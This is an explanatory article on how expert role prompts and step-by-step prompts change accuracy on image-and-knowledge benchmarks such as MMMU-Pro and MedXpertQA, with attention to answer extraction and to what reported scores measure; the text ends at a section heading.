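# How expert role prompts and step-by-step prompts affect benchmark accuracy, and what reported scores then measure

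## What are expert role prompts and step-by-step prompts, and how do they enter a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A developer that releases a model usually publishes a headline score for each benchmark, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly. The evaluator adds text to each question to make a prompt, which is everything the model receives before it replies, including images if the model is multimodal. Two common additions are expert role prompts, which tell the model that it is a specialist, such as a physician or a physicist, and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts, which ask for written reasoning before the final answer, often with the words "think step by step".

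Neither addition contains any information about the question itself, and a reader comparing two published scores may not know that either was used. How much does a model's score change when only the prompt changes, and why? The answer matters most for benchmarks that combine images with specialist knowledge, because people treat those scores as evidence of expert-level ability.

### One question under four prompts

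An invented test question includes a circuit diagram, given as an image, of a 12-volt battery connected in a single loop with two resistors labeled 4 Ω and 2 Ω. The accompanying text is a question about what current flows, with the options (A) 9 amperes, (B) 6 amperes, (C) 2 amperes and (D) 3 amperes. The right answer is C, because resistances on a single loop add up, here to 6 ohms, and 12 volts divided by 6 ohms gives 2 amperes. An evaluator could ask this question in at least four ways.

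| Prompt | System message | Instruction after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | Reply with the option letter only. |
| Expert role | You are an experienced electrical engineer. | Reply with the option letter only. |
| Step by step | None | Think step by step, then finish with a line giving "Answer:" and the letter. |
| Both | You are an experienced electrical engineer. | Think step by step, then finish with a line giving "Answer:" and the letter. |

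Chat models generally accept a system message and a user message as input. The system message, or system prompt, comes before the conversation and sets how the model should behave throughout. The user message holds the request, which here consists of the image, the question, the options and the closing instruction. A role usually goes in the system message, although an evaluator can put it in the user message. All four prompts are zero-shot, so they contain no worked examples. A few-shot prompt would begin with several solved circuit questions, from which the model could copy both the method and the layout of the answer.

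The prompts in the step-by-step rows make room for reasoning and also prescribe a final line that a scoring program can find. Real prompts do the same. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of college-level questions about images, uses a one-sentence direct prompt: "Answer directly with the option letter from the given choices." Its CoT prompt asks for step-by-step thinking and also specifies the form of the last line. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope supplies a near-identical template for the same benchmark. So a difference between direct and CoT scores on MMMU-Pro is not purely an effect of reasoning.

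Default set-ups can also include roles. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of specialist medical questions, includes a sample evaluation that opens with the system message "You are a helpful medical assistant." The user message then gives the question and ends by asking the model to think step by step. After the model writes its analysis, a second user message asks for the letter alone. This is the benchmark's ordinary procedure, not an experiment on prompts, and it is close to the "both" row of the table, with a milder role.

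### From reply to score

The ideal reply is the single letter C under the direct prompt, and a few lines of working followed by "Answer: C" under the step-by-step prompt. An expert role may change the vocabulary of the working, but the scoring program looks only for the chosen option. This step is called answer extraction, and programs usually do it with a regular expression, a search for a fixed pattern of characters.

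Suppose the model correctly replies "The current is 2 A." An extractor that searches for "Answer:" finds nothing. A looser one that accepts any lone capital letter from A to D mistakes the symbol for amperes for option A, which is 9 amperes. The evaluator marks the reply wrong in both cases.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in preliminary experiments for *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Small models and medically tuned models ignored the formatting instructions most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The researchers switched to a more tolerant grader, which accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. It would probably still reject "2 A", since the option reads "2 amperes".

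Evaluators disagree about what to do when the extractor finds no answer. In *MMMU* (2023), the benchmark on which MMMU-Pro is based, Yue, Ni and colleagues had the program pick an option at random. *Promptception* (2025), a study of prompt sensitivity in multimodal models, passes such replies to a second model, GPT-4o mini, which tries to identify the intended choice. *LEMON* (2026), a benchmark built on instructional videos, does much the same with GPT-4o and marks any reply that remains unreadable as incorrect. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) defends counting extraction failures as errors, because they partly reflect a model's ability to follow instructions. That argument is reasonable if the model will feed software that expects a letter, but weak if the aim is to find out whether the model understands a subject such as circuits.

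Accuracy depends on how unreadable replies are scored. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and the extractor can read every reply except 40 of the correct ones. Marking those 40 wrong gives a score of 56%. Picking an option at random for each gives 57% on average, and using a second reader that recovers every answer gives 60%.

The loss also depends on the prompt. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a text-only benchmark of 5,700 questions. Their regular expressions found no answer in 8.2% of replies to a zero-shot CoT prompt, against 0.6% when the prompt prescribed an answer format without asking for reasoning. With this extraction method, the two prompts scored almost the same, at 57.6% and 57.7%. When the researchers extracted answers from the same replies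 with xFinder, a language model trained for that task, the CoT prompt led by 2.3 percentage points, 60.3% to 58.0%.

xFinder has faults of its own. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning contradicted the final answer, and the better version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. Some of the recovered points may therefore be generous readings. Models of this size are also weak by current standards, and stronger ones probably lose fewer answers to formatting, though the GPT-5.1 case suggests that the loss does not vanish.

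Evaluators can also skip the reply and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option letter as its next piece of text. The weakness of this method is that it always returns a score, even when the model is about to write something else, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. It also does not work when free-form reasoning comes before the answer.

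Molfese and colleagues define accuracy as the share of questions on which the extracted answer matches the key. With the prompt written in explicitly, the definition becomes

Accuracy(f, p, s) = (1/N) × Σ 1[ s(f(p(qᵢ))) = aᵢ ]

Here qᵢ is the i-th of N questions together with its options and image, p is the template that turns it into a prompt, f is the model, s is the extractor and aᵢ is the correct answer. The bracket equals 1 when its two sides match and 0 otherwise. A headline score depends on p and s as well as f, though people tend to quote it as a property of f alone. To measure a prompt's effect, we change p and keep f and s fixed, but changing p also changes how many replies s can extract an answer from.

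### Ordinary models and reasoning models

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An ordinary model, such as GPT-4o, starts its visible reply immediately, so under the direct prompt its first token is the answer, and it has no written working to draw on. The step-by-step prompt lets it write intermediate results and use them in later steps. For example, once it has written "6 ohms", it can divide by that value in the next line.

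A reasoning model is trained to reason at length before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A direct-answer prompt therefore shortens the visible reply, but the model can still work through the problem first. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. In the medical results that Warner and colleagues published in May 2026, reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 ranked highest. Many of these models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they think before answering, which is partly why *Medmarks* reports 71 configurations of 61 models.

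Reasoning models and other models often receive different prompts within one comparison. Zuo and colleagues removed the system message for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, as the guidelines for those models recommend, and asked DeepSeek-R1 to put its final answer in a box. Two of the strongest models they tested therefore did not receive the medical-assistant role shown in their sample evaluation. The effect may well be negligible, but their results cannot show that.

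### MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA

Much of the evidence on images and specialist knowledge comes from two benchmarks. MMMU-Pro is a corrected version of MMMU, which has about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from art theory to mechanical engineering. Yue, Zheng and colleagues found that models could answer some of these questions without access to the images. One question asked for the labels of the five stages of a viral infection in a figure. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, wrote that it could not see the image, then used the standard order of the stages to choose the right option.

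To remove such questions, the researchers had four text-only models answer each MMMU question ten times without its images. They dropped a question if at least three of the models each got it right more than five times. From the remainder they sampled 1,800 questions, 60 per subject, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o proposed the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and human experts reviewed the result in two rounds, discarding 70 questions and leaving 1,730. Finally, annotators made a second version of every question by taking a photo or screenshot of it on a screen, so that the model gets the question and its options only as part of an image.

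The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of a model's scores on the ten-option version and the image-only version. MMMU-Pro ran every model with both the direct and the CoT prompt and reported the higher result, so the published scores of two models may come from different prompts.

Other testers use the same benchmark name for different set-ups. Artificial Analysis scores the 1,730 questions with ten options and extracts answers with regular expressions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Vals AI, another independent tester, ran a four-option version with the CoT prompt, and EvalScope also defaults to four options. The set-up makes a large difference to the score. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% on the image-only version.

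MedXpertQA has 4,460 questions in two parts. The text part has 2,455 questions with ten options each. The multimodal part, MedXpertQA MM, has 2,005 questions with five options each and 2,839 images, including X-rays, pathology slides, charts and photographs. Zuo and colleagues started with 37,543 questions from American licensing exams, 17 specialty board exams and image-rich sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge.

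They filtered this pool for difficulty twice. One filter measured how far the distribution of people's past answers was from the correct answer and kept the questions that had misled people most. The other removed any question that at least one of several small models answered correctly in all four of its attempts. Two larger models then reworded the remaining questions and wrote new wrong options, to reduce the chance that the questions were in a tested model's training data, and licensed physicians reviewed the results. People preparing for their licensing exams had scored about 43% on the text questions and 46% on the multimodal ones, while GPT-4o scored 30% and 43%. Scores on the two parts are not comparable, if only because random guessing would score 10% on the text questions and 20% on the multimodal ones.

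### Seeing, recalling and reasoning

Both benchmarks are knowledge-heavy, meaning that the answers depend on specialist facts that appear in neither the question nor the image. But the questions seldom require knowledge alone. To answer the circuit question, the model must see that the resistors share one loop and read their labels, recall that such resistances add and that current is voltage divided by resistance, and reason from those facts to 2 amperes. Yue and colleagues said that MMMU targets the same three skills: perception, knowledge and reasoning.

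A wrong letter does not show which of them failed. Option A, 9 amperes, would be the current if the resistors were on separate branches. A model could choose it by misreading the diagram, or by reading it correctly and applying the wrong rule. Expert annotators who examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning, but they had to settle some ambiguous cases by convention. In one, the model noticed the double circles in a computer-science diagram but did not know that they mark an "accept state". The annotators classified this as a knowledge error, although it looks much like a failure to read the image. GPT-4V is a 2023 model, and the proportions will differ for current models.

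MedXpertQA uses coarser categories. GPT-4o labelled each question *Reasoning* if it needs several complex steps, or *Understanding* if it mainly tests medical knowledge or image perception. Human reviewers checked about a tenth of the labels and found roughly 4% of those wrong. The labels are useful for testing whether a prompt helps with reasoning, but they cannot separate image perception from medical knowledge, because *Understanding* covers both.

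This separation suggests what each prompt could plausibly do. Writing out steps lets an ordinary model combine facts as it goes, so the gains are probably largest where combining them is the hard part. The steps do not make the image easier to read, and a model that misreads the wiring in its first line may reason correctly from there and still reach the wrong answer of 9 amperes. An expert role does not supply missing facts either. At most, it could change which stored facts the model uses or how it approaches the problem.

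## When does asking for step-by-step reasoning raise scores on image questions?

Chain-of-thought prompting was first used on text problems. Early in 2022, researchers at Google found that large language models solved more arithmetic problems when the prompt included a few examples with written-out reasoning. Later that year, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect without the examples. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then sent the model's reasoning back to it with a request for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The two-message procedure in MedXpertQA works the same way.

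Later work found that the gain depends heavily on the subject. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled results from more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting helped substantially with mathematics and symbolic reasoning but helped little with other tasks. On MMLU, a text benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, CoT and direct answers scored almost the same unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

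Image questions require a model to get the facts from a picture, a step those text experiments did not involve. The working for the circuit question contains equals signs, so CoT should help a model that has read the diagram correctly. It is less clear what a model gains by writing several lines before answering a question about a painting's style, where the working has no equals signs.

### Direct and CoT prompts on MMMU-Pro

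Yue and colleagues tested models on MMMU-Pro with a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt. On the ten-option version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% with the direct prompt and 55.0% with CoT, a gain of 12.3 points, or a little over 210 of the 1,730 questions. Some models lost accuracy with CoT, notably the open-weight VILA-1.5-40B. Yue and colleagues conclude that CoT "generally improves performance" in the abstract of the version published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025.

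For two models, GPT-4o and the open-weight LLaVA-OneVision-72B (72 billion parameters), they also give the results by discipline on the image-only version.

| Discipline | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | Change (points) | LLaVA-OneVision, direct | LLaVA-OneVision, CoT | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 42.79% | 57.45% | +14.66 | 24.50% | 29.26% | +4.76 |
| Technology and engineering | 23.23% | 37.72% | +14.49 | 20.65% | 22.98% | +2.33 |
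| Science | 38.46% | 46.67% | +8.22 | 22.61% | 23.89% | +1.28 |
| Health and medicine | 44.34% | 49.68% | +5.34 | 20.78% | 19.22% | −1.56 |
| Humanities and social science | 57.87% | 60.08% | +2.21 | 36.60% | 32.14% | −4.46 |
| Art and design | 61.55% | 63.14% | +1.58 | 37.53% | 20.42% | −17.12 |

GPT-4o gained most in business, which includes accounting and finance, and in technology and engineering. Its gain in art and design was about four questions out of at most 240, which could easily be chance. This resembles the pattern Sprague and colleagues found in text, where step-by-step reasoning helped on questions that involve calculation. But the disciplines with the most calculation also had the most room for improvement, since GPT-4o's direct answers were already right 62% of the time in art and design and only 23% of the time in technology and engineering. The table doesn't show which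 of these explains the larger gains.

For LLaVA-OneVision-72B, the disciplines rank in the same order by change in score, but every change is less favorable. Art and design was its best discipline under the direct prompt and its second worst under CoT. The model got about 40 fewer of those questions right, too many to attribute to chance. Yue and colleagues suggest that CoT works less well where a question calls for subjective interpretation. But GPT-4o's score on the same questions did not fall, so the questions alone cannot explain the loss. Whether a model can write something accurate and useful about a picture probably matters too. If it can't, the extra text may lead it away from a reasonable first impression.

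### The prompt behind the published ranking

MMMU-Pro counts the higher of each model's scores under a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads the published ten-option results with 55.0%. Its direct score would have put it fifth, behind GPT-4o (54.0%), two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro (49.4% and 46.5%) and Qwen2-VL-72B (49.2%), but that comparison is unfair to Claude because the other four keep their better score. If every model had received only the direct prompt, some of the others would have dropped too, and Claude could have finished anywhere from first to fifth. MMMU-Pro charts both prompts for further models but does not print the values, so the exact order under a single prompt is unknown.

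The two models in the table above can be compared like for like. If each discipline is weighted by its number of subjects, GPT-4o scores about 42% with the direct prompt and 51% with CoT, while LLaVA-OneVision-72B scores about 26% and 24%. GPT-4o leads with both prompts, but its lead grows from about 16 points to about 26 with CoT. The choice of prompt would therefore have substantially changed an estimate of how far open-weight models lagged behind GPT-4o in 2024.

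These averages also conflict with the rule. LLaVA-OneVision-72B's higher score on the image-only version should be about 26%, but the published figure is 24.0%. The likely reason is a third prompt, under which the model writes out the question in the image before solving it step by step. Yue and colleagues compared this prompt with the ordinary CoT prompt on 13 models. For all 13, the image-only score in the main results equals the score with transcription, even though GPT-4o mini and LLaVA-NeXT-72B did slightly better with the ordinary prompt (35.6% against 35.2%, and 20.0% against 19.2%).

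The discrepancies are small, but they could change the ranking where scores are close. A score of 26% would move LLaVA-OneVision-72B above three smaller models, InternVL2-8B, Pixtral-12B and MiniCPM-V2.6, if their scores stayed the same. Discrepancies like these also mean that a stated prompting policy may not describe every number in a table.

All of these models date from 2024. By September 1, 2026, the best result in Vals AI's runs of the easier four-option version was 90.64%, from Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI had by then stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores had saturated. A model at that level could gain less than ten points from any prompt. The 2024 comparison is still evidence of how the two prompts affect models that do not reason by default.

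### Gains and losses across twelve kinds of task

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader experiment on somewhat newer models. Jin, Zhu and colleagues gave direct and chain-of-thought prompts to 14 models that do not reason by default, ranging from Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested six kinds of task that mainly require perception and six that mainly require reasoning, sampling 200 to 600 questions for each kind from existing benchmarks.

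Their CoT prompt tells the model to think through the problem "as an internal monologue" and then answer. For most tasks, the final answer goes in the same kind of box under both prompts, so the two conditions differ less in layout than MMMU-Pro's do. The largest average changes were as follows.

| Task | Source of the questions | What the model has to do | Average change with CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
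| Mathematical reasoning | MathVerse | Solve problems with a figure | +6.1 |
| Multi-image reasoning | MUIRBench | Compare or combine several images | +4.9 |
| Scientific reasoning | MMMU | Answer college-level questions | +2.9 |
| Knowledge-based questions | A-OKVQA | Combine a photo with general knowledge | −3.3 |
| Visual grounding | RefCOCO and RefCOCOg | Give the coordinates of a described object | −4.6 |
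| Object counting | Super-CLEVR | Count the objects in a scene | −4.8 |

The gains in the top three rows held for almost all the models. On logical and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to gain accuracy while smaller ones often lost it. The contrast between GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision-72B fits this pattern, although the two differ in much more than size.

The row on knowledge-based questions could mislead readers interested in specialist benchmarks, because the questions in A-OKVQA are about everyday photos. In one example, the model is given a tennis-related picture and must pick the famous man associated with the sport from John McEnroe, David Beckham, Wayne Rooney and Tiger Woods. A model that recognizes the sport has almost nothing left to work out. Questions that combine images with specialist knowledge appear under scientific reasoning, where Jin and colleagues used 200 questions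 from MMMU and found an average gain.

That 2.9-point gain is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 12.3 on MMMU-Pro. The models, prompt wording and questions all differ, and MMMU usually offers four options and still contains the items that text-only models can answer. The sample of 200 questions is also small, and each model answered each question only once per prompt, at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes replies vary from run to run. If CoT changes whether an answer is right on one question in five, the standard error of a single model's change is about 3.2 points. Averaging over 14 models removes some of this noise, but all 14 answered the same 200 questions. The 2.9 is therefore a rough estimate, and the 6.1-point gain in mathematics is more reliable.

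An earlier benchmark, *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also found that CoT often lowered accuracy on perception-heavy questions. It covers everyday scenes, space and time, reading text in images, mathematics, science and logic. It tested GPT-4o and several models built for reasoning, including LLaVA-CoT, Mulberry, two sizes of InternVL2.5-MPO and, on a sample of 150 questions, Kimi k1.5. The CoT prompt asked for all intermediate reasoning followed by the answer, while the direct prompt allowed only the answer. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, so the losses are unlikely to come from a rigid pattern search missing correct answers.

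CoT can also raise scores on visual questions. *MM-CoT* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about images and videos, tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one of its prompt comparisons, CoT scored roughly 4 to 16 points higher than direct answers on all seven measures. The benchmark's questions require the model to reason about what it sees, not just name or locate it.

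Some chart questions only require perception, such as reading the height of one bar. Others, such as finding the year with the largest percentage increase, take several readings and some arithmetic. Neither *Look Light, Think Heavy* nor MME-CoT reports separate scores for charts, though one of the text-reading benchmarks that Jin and colleagues used includes them. Based on the other results, we expect CoT to help with chart questions that take several steps, and to have little effect or do some harm on those that only require reading a value.

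### Intermediate steps as extra computation

The most common explanation for the gains is that written steps give the model more computation to work with, since it does a roughly fixed amount for each token and can build on what it has already written. In symbols, with I for the image, q for the question and prompt, r for the written reasoning and a for the answer:

P(a | I, q) = Σ P(r | I, q) × P(a | I, q, r)

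The sum runs over all the reasoning texts the model might write. CoT raises accuracy if the reasoning the model tends to write makes the right answer more likely than answering immediately would. If the model tends to write misleading reasoning, the formula gives a lower score.

Jin and colleagues give an example where reasoning step by step clearly helps. A figure shows four angles that together form a straight line, marked x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, and the question asks for x. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 when asked directly. When asked to reason, it set the sum of the angles equal to 180 degrees, put the fractions over 12 to get 15x/12 = 180, and got the correct answer, 144. The four labels are easy to read, and nearly all of the difficulty is in the algebra.

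The explanation also applies to the gain on multi-image questions. The researchers noticed that models tend to describe each image in turn and then reason from the descriptions. The models are then comparing text instead of images, which is closer to what they do well. The method should fail when the descriptions leave out a detail needed to answer the question.

The transcription prompt in MMMU-Pro makes the model copy out the question before reasoning about it, which incidentally tests whether extra tokens alone raise accuracy. Across the 13 models, the copying changed accuracy by less than one point on average. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for InternVL2-40B, and two models lost slightly. So the benefit of step-by-step reasoning seems to come from steps that help solve the problem, and copying text the model could already read does little. The test is imperfect because some models may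 transcribe the question without being told to.

GPT-4o also wrote more description and less analysis when the question came only as an image. Yue and colleagues had another language model sort the sentences in its replies into these two categories. Replies averaged 49 tokens of description and 360 of analysis when the question was supplied as text, compared with 108 and 258 on the image-only version. The researchers suggest that the effort of processing the image leaves less for extended reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the extra description came from the transcription prompt, which seems to have been used to obtain the image-only scores.

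Some right answers under CoT do not come from correct reasoning. One MMMU-Pro question asks for the maximum shear stress in a steel beam and a common approximation to it. On the image-only version, GPT-4o correctly calculated the approximation as 166.7 psi (pounds per square inch). It then calculated the exact stress as 250 psi, revised this to "roughly" 186.9 psi given the options, and chose the correct option, which lists 196.9 and 166.7. The correct approximation had narrowed the options even though the exact calculation was wrong. Such an answer is scored as correct on a multiple-choice test, so part of a CoT gain may reflect better elimination of wrong options.

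Each extra step is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model counts objects correctly 80% of the time when it answers immediately. If it writes three sentences first, and each has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that spoils the answer, its accuracy falls to 0.80 × 0.98³, or about 75%. These figures are invented, but the loss is about the size of the average loss on counting. The risk is worth taking on a hard algebra problem because the immediate answer is so often wrong.

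In a published example of such a mistake, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to count the items in a scene. It wrote a numbered list of seven vehicles and answered seven, but there were nine. The list makes the answer look careful, but it includes only what the model detected. Jin and colleagues suggest that reasoning steps are unnecessary or distracting in such tasks.

### Committing to an answer too early

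A direct prompt makes the model answer immediately. A step-by-step prompt is supposed to delay the answer until after the reasoning, and telling the model to put the answer on the last line helps. But the model can still choose an answer in its first sentence and spend the rest of the reply justifying it, so the steps make the reply longer without changing the result.

One MMMU-Pro question shows a floor plan with an even grid of dots and asks which structural system the architect probably used. The correct option is a skeletal structure. On the image-only version, GPT-4o identified the dots as probably columns, associated columns with the post-and-lintel system and chose that option. With the question supplied as text, it went through all ten options and again chose post and lintel, even though its reasoning included that a skeletal structure would fit the grid and that "trabeated system",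 another option, is a different name for post and lintel. That equivalence was a good reason to reject post and lintel, since only one option could be correct.

A CoT prompt can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In a puzzle from *Look Light, Think Heavy*, a hexagon holds the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and a question mark. Asked directly, GPT-4o correctly answered 3, presumably because the numbers pair off to make ten. With the CoT prompt, it started from the wrong pairs and tried sums of two, sums of three and averages. It then derived 6 from a pattern it had already found to be inconsistent, and finally answered 8.

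Transcripts like these show that both failures happen, but not how often, because researchers pick examples to illustrate a point. To measure early commitment, an experimenter could interrupt the reasoning at regular intervals, ask for the answer each time and count how often it changes. If the answer seldom changed after the first sentence, the remaining text would have little effect on it. Without such measurements on image questions, early commitment is a plausible but unproven cause of small gains.

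### Attention drifting away from the image

Jin and colleagues favor another explanation for the losses, that models attend to the image early and then rely more and more on their own text. They support it with several kinds of evidence, mostly from models that write long reasoning by default.

OpenAI's o4-mini broke mathematical and logical problems into short sub-questions, each covering one necessary step. Some sub-questions depended on the image, such as spotting which shapes are similar, and others needed only text, such as solving the resulting equation. GPT-4.1 filtered them, and a manual check found 93.0% of the mathematical and 88.5% of the logical sub-questions to be sound. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions than on the textual ones. Accuracy on the visual sub-questions also tracked accuracy on the full problems more closely than accuracy on the textual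 ones did.

This is good evidence that the visual steps are the harder ones, at least on these two kinds of problem. It does not show that CoT makes them harder, but it does suggest a limit on what CoT can add, because writing out the steps mostly helps with the part the models already handle better.

Jin and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers adds some support. They attributed more than 80% of CoT's errors on logical puzzles to visual reasoning, meaning that the model perceived the image correctly but drew a wrong conclusion from it. Yue and colleagues classed 60 of GPT-4o's errors on the image-only version of MMMU-Pro as 46% reasoning, 27% perception and 25% missing knowledge. Neither team found perception to be the main problem, though their categories may differ, and an error that Jin's team calls visual reasoning might count as plain reasoning for Yue's.

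The researchers then split each reasoning text into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark visual reflection, where the model rechecks or doubts its reading of the image, and verbal reflection, where it questions its argument. Verbal reflection became more frequent until around the middle of the text and then less frequent, while visual reflection declined from start to finish.

Visual reflection should decline in any well-organized solution to a problem like the circuit question, because a person who has read the two labels has no reason to look at the diagram again. The decline is a weakness only if the model continues without checking the image when a second look would have corrected an error.

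Jin and colleagues covered the crucial part of each image with a mosaic, so that the question had no answer. The models expressed more doubt about the image and their reasoning but seldom declined to answer, so their reflection had little effect on what they did. In one such case, OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge images while it reasons, identified the blurred region, zoomed in and concluded that it could not answer. This is only one example, but it suggests that the weakness comes from reasoning in text alone and that a model able to return to the image might avoid it.

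The last piece of evidence comes from attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, the share of attention on image tokens fell as the reasoning grew longer, while the share on the model's own text rose. The researchers present similar analyses for three other models.

Some of that fall is unavoidable, because the attention weights at each step add up to one and every new token takes a share. If an image takes up 1,000 tokens, the question takes up 50, and the model spreads its attention evenly, the image's share drops from 95% at the start to 49% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, without any change in how the model treats it. A fall is evidence of neglect only if it is faster than this. Even then, a low weight does not prove that the model has lost the information, because the text it has already written may contain what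 it needs.

The losses this evidence is supposed to explain come from ordinary models, whose replies to a CoT prompt are often short. In the published examples for counting and text reading, the reasoning fits in a few lines, so attention has little time to drift. Drift seems a better explanation for failures on long visual puzzles than for the losses in counting or in locating objects.

### Failures of format

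A score can also fall because the scoring program cannot extract an answer from the reply. Yue and colleagues offer this as a possible cause of VILA-1.5-40B's decline. They suspect that the model has trouble following instructions, which would make it worse at both producing an explanation and ending with the required line. Molfese and colleagues found the same weakness in small text models, which gave far more replies that the program could not read with CoT than with a prompt that only specified a format. Rescoring VILA's replies with a more tolerant extraction method would show how much of its decline comes from failed extraction.

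Formatting problems are a less convincing explanation for LLaVA-OneVision-72B's drop from 37.5% to 20.4% in art and design. To cause the whole drop, about 46% of its replies would have to be unreadable if the scoring program marks such replies wrong, or about 62% if it picks one of ten options at random. Yet with the same instructions, the model improved in business, science and engineering. Its replies about art may be longer and more likely to stray from the required ending, but the difference between disciplines would have to be extreme. Most of the drop is probably due to a real change in the answers.

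Visual grounding has a different format problem. The reference answers describe a rectangle by one corner, a width and a height, while the prompts call only for coordinates in JSON. In the published example, InternVL3-38B answered the direct prompt with a bare list of four numbers that makes sense only as a corner, a width and a height. With the CoT prompt, it gave two labeled corners. Neither answer is close to the reference as written, but a program that expects one layout would misread the other even when the model has found the right object. The printed prompts also call for an option letter, although the task has no options. If CoT makes models switch layouts more often, some of the 4.6-point loss in visual grounding comes from how the experiment recorded answers, and CoT harms perception less than the average suggests.

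## Does telling a model that it is an expert make it more accurate?

Any gain in accuracy from an expert role must come from a change in how the model uses what it already has, because the role gives it neither missing facts nor room to reason.

The usual argument for such a change starts from training. A language model learns to continue text, and its training text includes careful answers by specialists as well as confident mistakes by amateurs. If the prompt introduces the writer as a specialist, specialist-like text becomes a more likely continuation, and specialists are right more often. With q for the question, a for the right answer and k for the kind of writer that the reply resembles, the idea is

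P(a | q) = Σ P(k | q) × P(a | q, k)

A role changes P(k | q), the weight on each kind of writer. To take invented figures, suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it writes like an expert and 40% of the time when it writes like a layperson. If its training as an assistant already makes it write like an expert 95% of the time, and like a layperson otherwise, its accuracy is 78%. A role that always makes it write like an expert raises its accuracy by only 2 points, while one that always makes it write like a layperson lowers it by 38. On this account, a role can lower a competent model's accuracy much more than it can raise it.

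Developers have encouraged role prompting. In an earlier guide, Anthropic called it "the most powerful way to use system prompts with Claude" and listed better accuracy among its benefits, with legal analysis and financial modeling as examples. Anthropic's newer guide, *Prompting best practices*, makes the more modest claim that a role focuses Claude's "behavior and tone". Google Cloud lists "Assign a role" among its best practices, and one of its prompt templates opens with a persona, such as a "math teacher" or "automotive expert".

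### Early gains from role-play

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, reported some of the first large gains. They tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on twelve sets of reasoning problems. For the math problems, they first told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students. They then added a reply accepting the role, chosen from several the model had written, followed by the test question.

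This set-up beat the plain question on ten of the twelve sets. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on Last Letter, where the model must join the last letters of several words.

The Last Letter gain seems to come from reasoning. GPT-3.5 usually answered these problems without any working, and the role made it write out the letters one by one. It also usually skipped the working on two other tasks until given a role. These were tracking a coin through a series of flips and tracking objects that people swap. "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy more than the role did on both, to 98.8% versus 89.4% for the coin and 73.5% versus 67.7% for the objects. Kong and colleagues describe role-play as an implicit trigger for chain-of-thought reasoning. Their Last Letter prompt described the task in some detail as well as assigning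 a role.

GPT-3.5 already wrote out its reasoning on the other nine sets. Its accuracy changed by less than three points on seven of them and improved substantially only on AQuA and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The researchers then tested different roles on those two sets, using the same kind of opening exchange each time.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
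| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The farmer role scored about as high as the mathematician role on both sets. On AQuA, which has 254 test questions, the difference was one question. Most of the gain from the mathematician role therefore seems to come from something other than mathematical expertise, perhaps the conversational opening. The two roles that implied weak math skills scored lower than using no role, as the rough model above would predict.

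A bare role also raised accuracy much less than the full exchange did. Given "You are a math teacher" and a request to answer the question, the model scored 57.1% on AQuA. That was nine more correct answers than with no role, a difference that could be chance. Kong and colleagues compared four versions of the teacher prompt on AQuA and used the highest-scoring one for their main results, so the ten-point gain may be somewhat inflated.

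### 162 roles and no reliable winner

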